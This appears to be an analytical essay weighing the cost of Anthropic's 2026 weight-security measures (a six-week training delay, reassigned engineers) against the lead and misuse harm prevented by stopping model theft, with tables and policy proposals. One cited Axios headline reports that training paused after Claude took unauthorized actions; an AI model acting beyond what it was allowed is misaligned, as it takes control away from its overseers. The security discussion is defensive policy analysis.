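When Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October, it told investors that protecting its weights and other intellectual property from theft had caused a delay of more than a month (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, 2026). It warned that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

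Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. It accepts that the company probably did move something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, so the delay did not interrupt what it was selling. The commentary also mentions a delay that did more damage to Anthropic's position, when it held Mythos back from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

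The six-week delay is an imperfect measure of the time Anthropic loses to weight security. Part of it goes to alignment work, which Anthropic might have wanted to do anyway, and UA.News reports that research continues on a smaller scale during the delay.

Measuring only the delay also leaves out staff time. Anthropic reassigned dozens of technical employees to safety and protection and is moving more than 100 others, according to the same report. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) had earlier reported that about 150 product engineers moved to the security, reliability and privacy teams. Those engineers would otherwise have been improving products. In return, Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It has not said how many could have led to the theft of a model.

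Rules that slow everyone down slightly may eventually set a company back more than a single delay. If restricted access makes research 4% slower, the company loses about 1.4 months over three years, as much as it lost by postponing the training run. At 10%, it loses 3.6 months. Brundage gives a 50% slowdown as an example of something no company could accept, and at that rate the company would lose 18 months over three years.

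### Comparing the two losses

Suppose better security lowers the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. On average, it then saves a fifth of the lead that the developer would lose to a theft. With a multiplier of 5 and four months of use, that is 3.2 months, more than twice the 1.4 months lost to Anthropic's delay. With a multiplier of 1.2, the saving is only 0.16 months, about five days. The saving equals the loss from the delay at a multiplier of 2.75, well above what a thief with good tools of its own could probably get in 2026.

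This comparison overstates the benefit of security when free models keep catching up, because it measures progress at the thief's old pace, which the thief would not have kept. If a free model as good as the stolen one appears after four months, the thief's research would speed up then even without a theft. With a multiplier of 5, the thief would make up the missing 16 months of progress in 3.2 months. The theft therefore brings the thief's schedule forward by 3.2 months, and better security saves 0.64 months on average.

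In general, the theft brings the schedule forward by (1 − 1/m)T months. This can't exceed T, however powerful the model is, because the thief only got a tool T months early. The table shows the results of both ways of counting, in months, for four months of use.

| Multiplier | Progress the thief gains | Average saving from security | Schedule brought forward | Average saving from security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
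| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 1.7 | 2.8 | 0.56 | 1.65 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 16 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.64 |

On the stricter count, a six-week delay loses more lead than it saves at every multiplier, unless it lowers the chance of theft by at least 35 percentage points. But that count assumes that the free model is as good at research as the stolen one, and nobody has measured how far free models lag in AI research. If no free model matched the stolen one in research for a year, the theft could bring the thief's schedule forward by up to 9.6 months at a multiplier of 5. Lowering the chance of such a theft by 20 percentage points would save 1.9 months of lead, more than the delay loses.

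The case for accepting a delay is therefore strongest for a model that greatly speeds up research and that no one else is about to publish. By the end of 2026, some companies had unreleased models that may have met the second condition, but METR's estimate suggests that these models did not yet greatly speed up research.

Losing lead also matters more against some competitors than others. A delay shrinks the developer's lead over every competitor, including equally careful ones, while a theft helps only the thief and whoever gets the model from him. If Anthropic loses six weeks of its lead over an equally careful company, the public may be no worse off. The delay can even be useful if the developer spends it on alignment. Amodei wants companies to slow down for that work, and Anthropic is spending part of the six weeks on it.

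The most important harm left out of a comparison based only on lead is misuse. A criminal who steals a model to hack hospitals may never train a model of his own, in which case the theft doesn't shorten the developer's lead. In the earlier example with 12 months to adapt and a four-month lag, publishing stolen weights added as much harm as 3.33 months at the full initial rate. Lowering the chance of publication by 20 percentage points would prevent an average of two thirds of a month of harm at that rate, even if the model were useless for research. A company that counted only months of lead might decide that security wasn't worth losing six weeks of lead, and leave other people to bear that harm.

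### How much to spend

Brundage uses "security doomers" for people who think that nobody can protect AI systems from the most capable states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He considers this view reasonable. Attackers need to succeed only once, and they can afford to spend a great deal. Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's heavily protected uranium enrichment plant, reportedly cost about a billion dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to the doomers' view, since they would settle for security that keeps out terrorists and disloyal employees.

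Brundage disagrees with them about the weights in particular. He suspects it would cost too much to protect most research secrets, because an employee can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two. The weights are a file of several terabytes, which nobody can memorise, and a company can limit how fast that file could leave its data centre. Almost everyone who uses a model, including most of the developer's own researchers, needs only its answers, not direct access to the file.

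He compares weights to the most important private keys in cryptography, the secret numbers that secure internet connections depend on. A stolen key could be worth billions of dollars, yet companies routinely keep these keys safe while billions of people rely on them every day. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because a private key is tiny and can stay inside a small, specialised device, while a frontier model has to be spread across many chips to work. Researchers also retrain and modify models, which they don't need to do with keys.

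In Brundage's picture of success, nobody can move the weights out of a data centre unless several people approve, and equipment at both ends of every cable lets only certain kinds of data through. The company can tighten or relax the rules depending on how sensitive the model is. He does not want this for every AI system. He wants stealing a model to cost much more than building an equivalent one, which is a more modest aim than perfect secrecy.

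That aim gets harder to achieve as it becomes cheaper for followers to catch up, but also less important, because a thief gains little from stealing a model he could easily build. This fits the calculations above, in which security is worth most for models that others cannot match soon.

Brundage also thinks that companies should not have to bear the cost alone. In early 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, he asked governments and charitable funders to pay for work on confidential computing, a set of chip features that protect data even while a computer is using it. By most accounts, the features available then could not handle a full-sized frontier model. He also asked them to fund free, well-documented software that lets researchers use and retrain a model without being able to copy it. If such tools worked, a company could have better security with much less delay.

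Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the *Financial Times* that AI companies could do much more for security and "should frankly be required to". Rosen also wants the government to help by sharing classified threat assessments and lending its specialists.

A security requirement would solve part of the problem that worries Brundage. A company that delays training by six weeks on its own loses six weeks to all its competitors. If every American company has to do the same, they keep their positions relative to one another and lose ground only to companies abroad. Those that had already spent the most on security would lose the least. But a rule that covers every model could impose expensive protection on models that free ones already match, which would achieve very little.

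Amodei's proposals for legislation are broadly similar. The Associated Press quotes him as wanting to block the training or deployment of models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match. This would tie the burden on developers to what their models can do. It would also suit Anthropic, which has already done some of the work, though that doesn't make it a bad idea.

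Anthropic once planned to apply such a rule to itself. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* describes the 2025 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic said it would introduce stronger security before rolling out a model that could fully do the job of one of its entry-level researchers or accelerate AI development too much. It made the same promise for models that could help a moderately well-funded state programme develop chemical or biological weapons. The policy thus treated research ability as a reason for security separate from the danger of misuse.

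The current policy also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from its report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. This is one researcher's interpretation, and much of the acceleration still came from people using AI as an assistant. But Anthropic had admitted only three months earlier that its security could not stop government-backed hackers, so its research had sped up before it had the protection that a much larger speedup would justify.

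Companies cannot wait until a model makes research five times as fast before they start work on security. The SL5 Task Force hopes to make the highest level of security attainable by 2028 or 2029, while Anthropic's estimated acceleration rose from at least 1.5 to about 1.9 within six weeks, partly because METR counted newer models. A company that considered only what a thief could gain in 2026 might decide that security was not worth a few weeks' delay, and then be unable to protect the fivefold model when it arrived.
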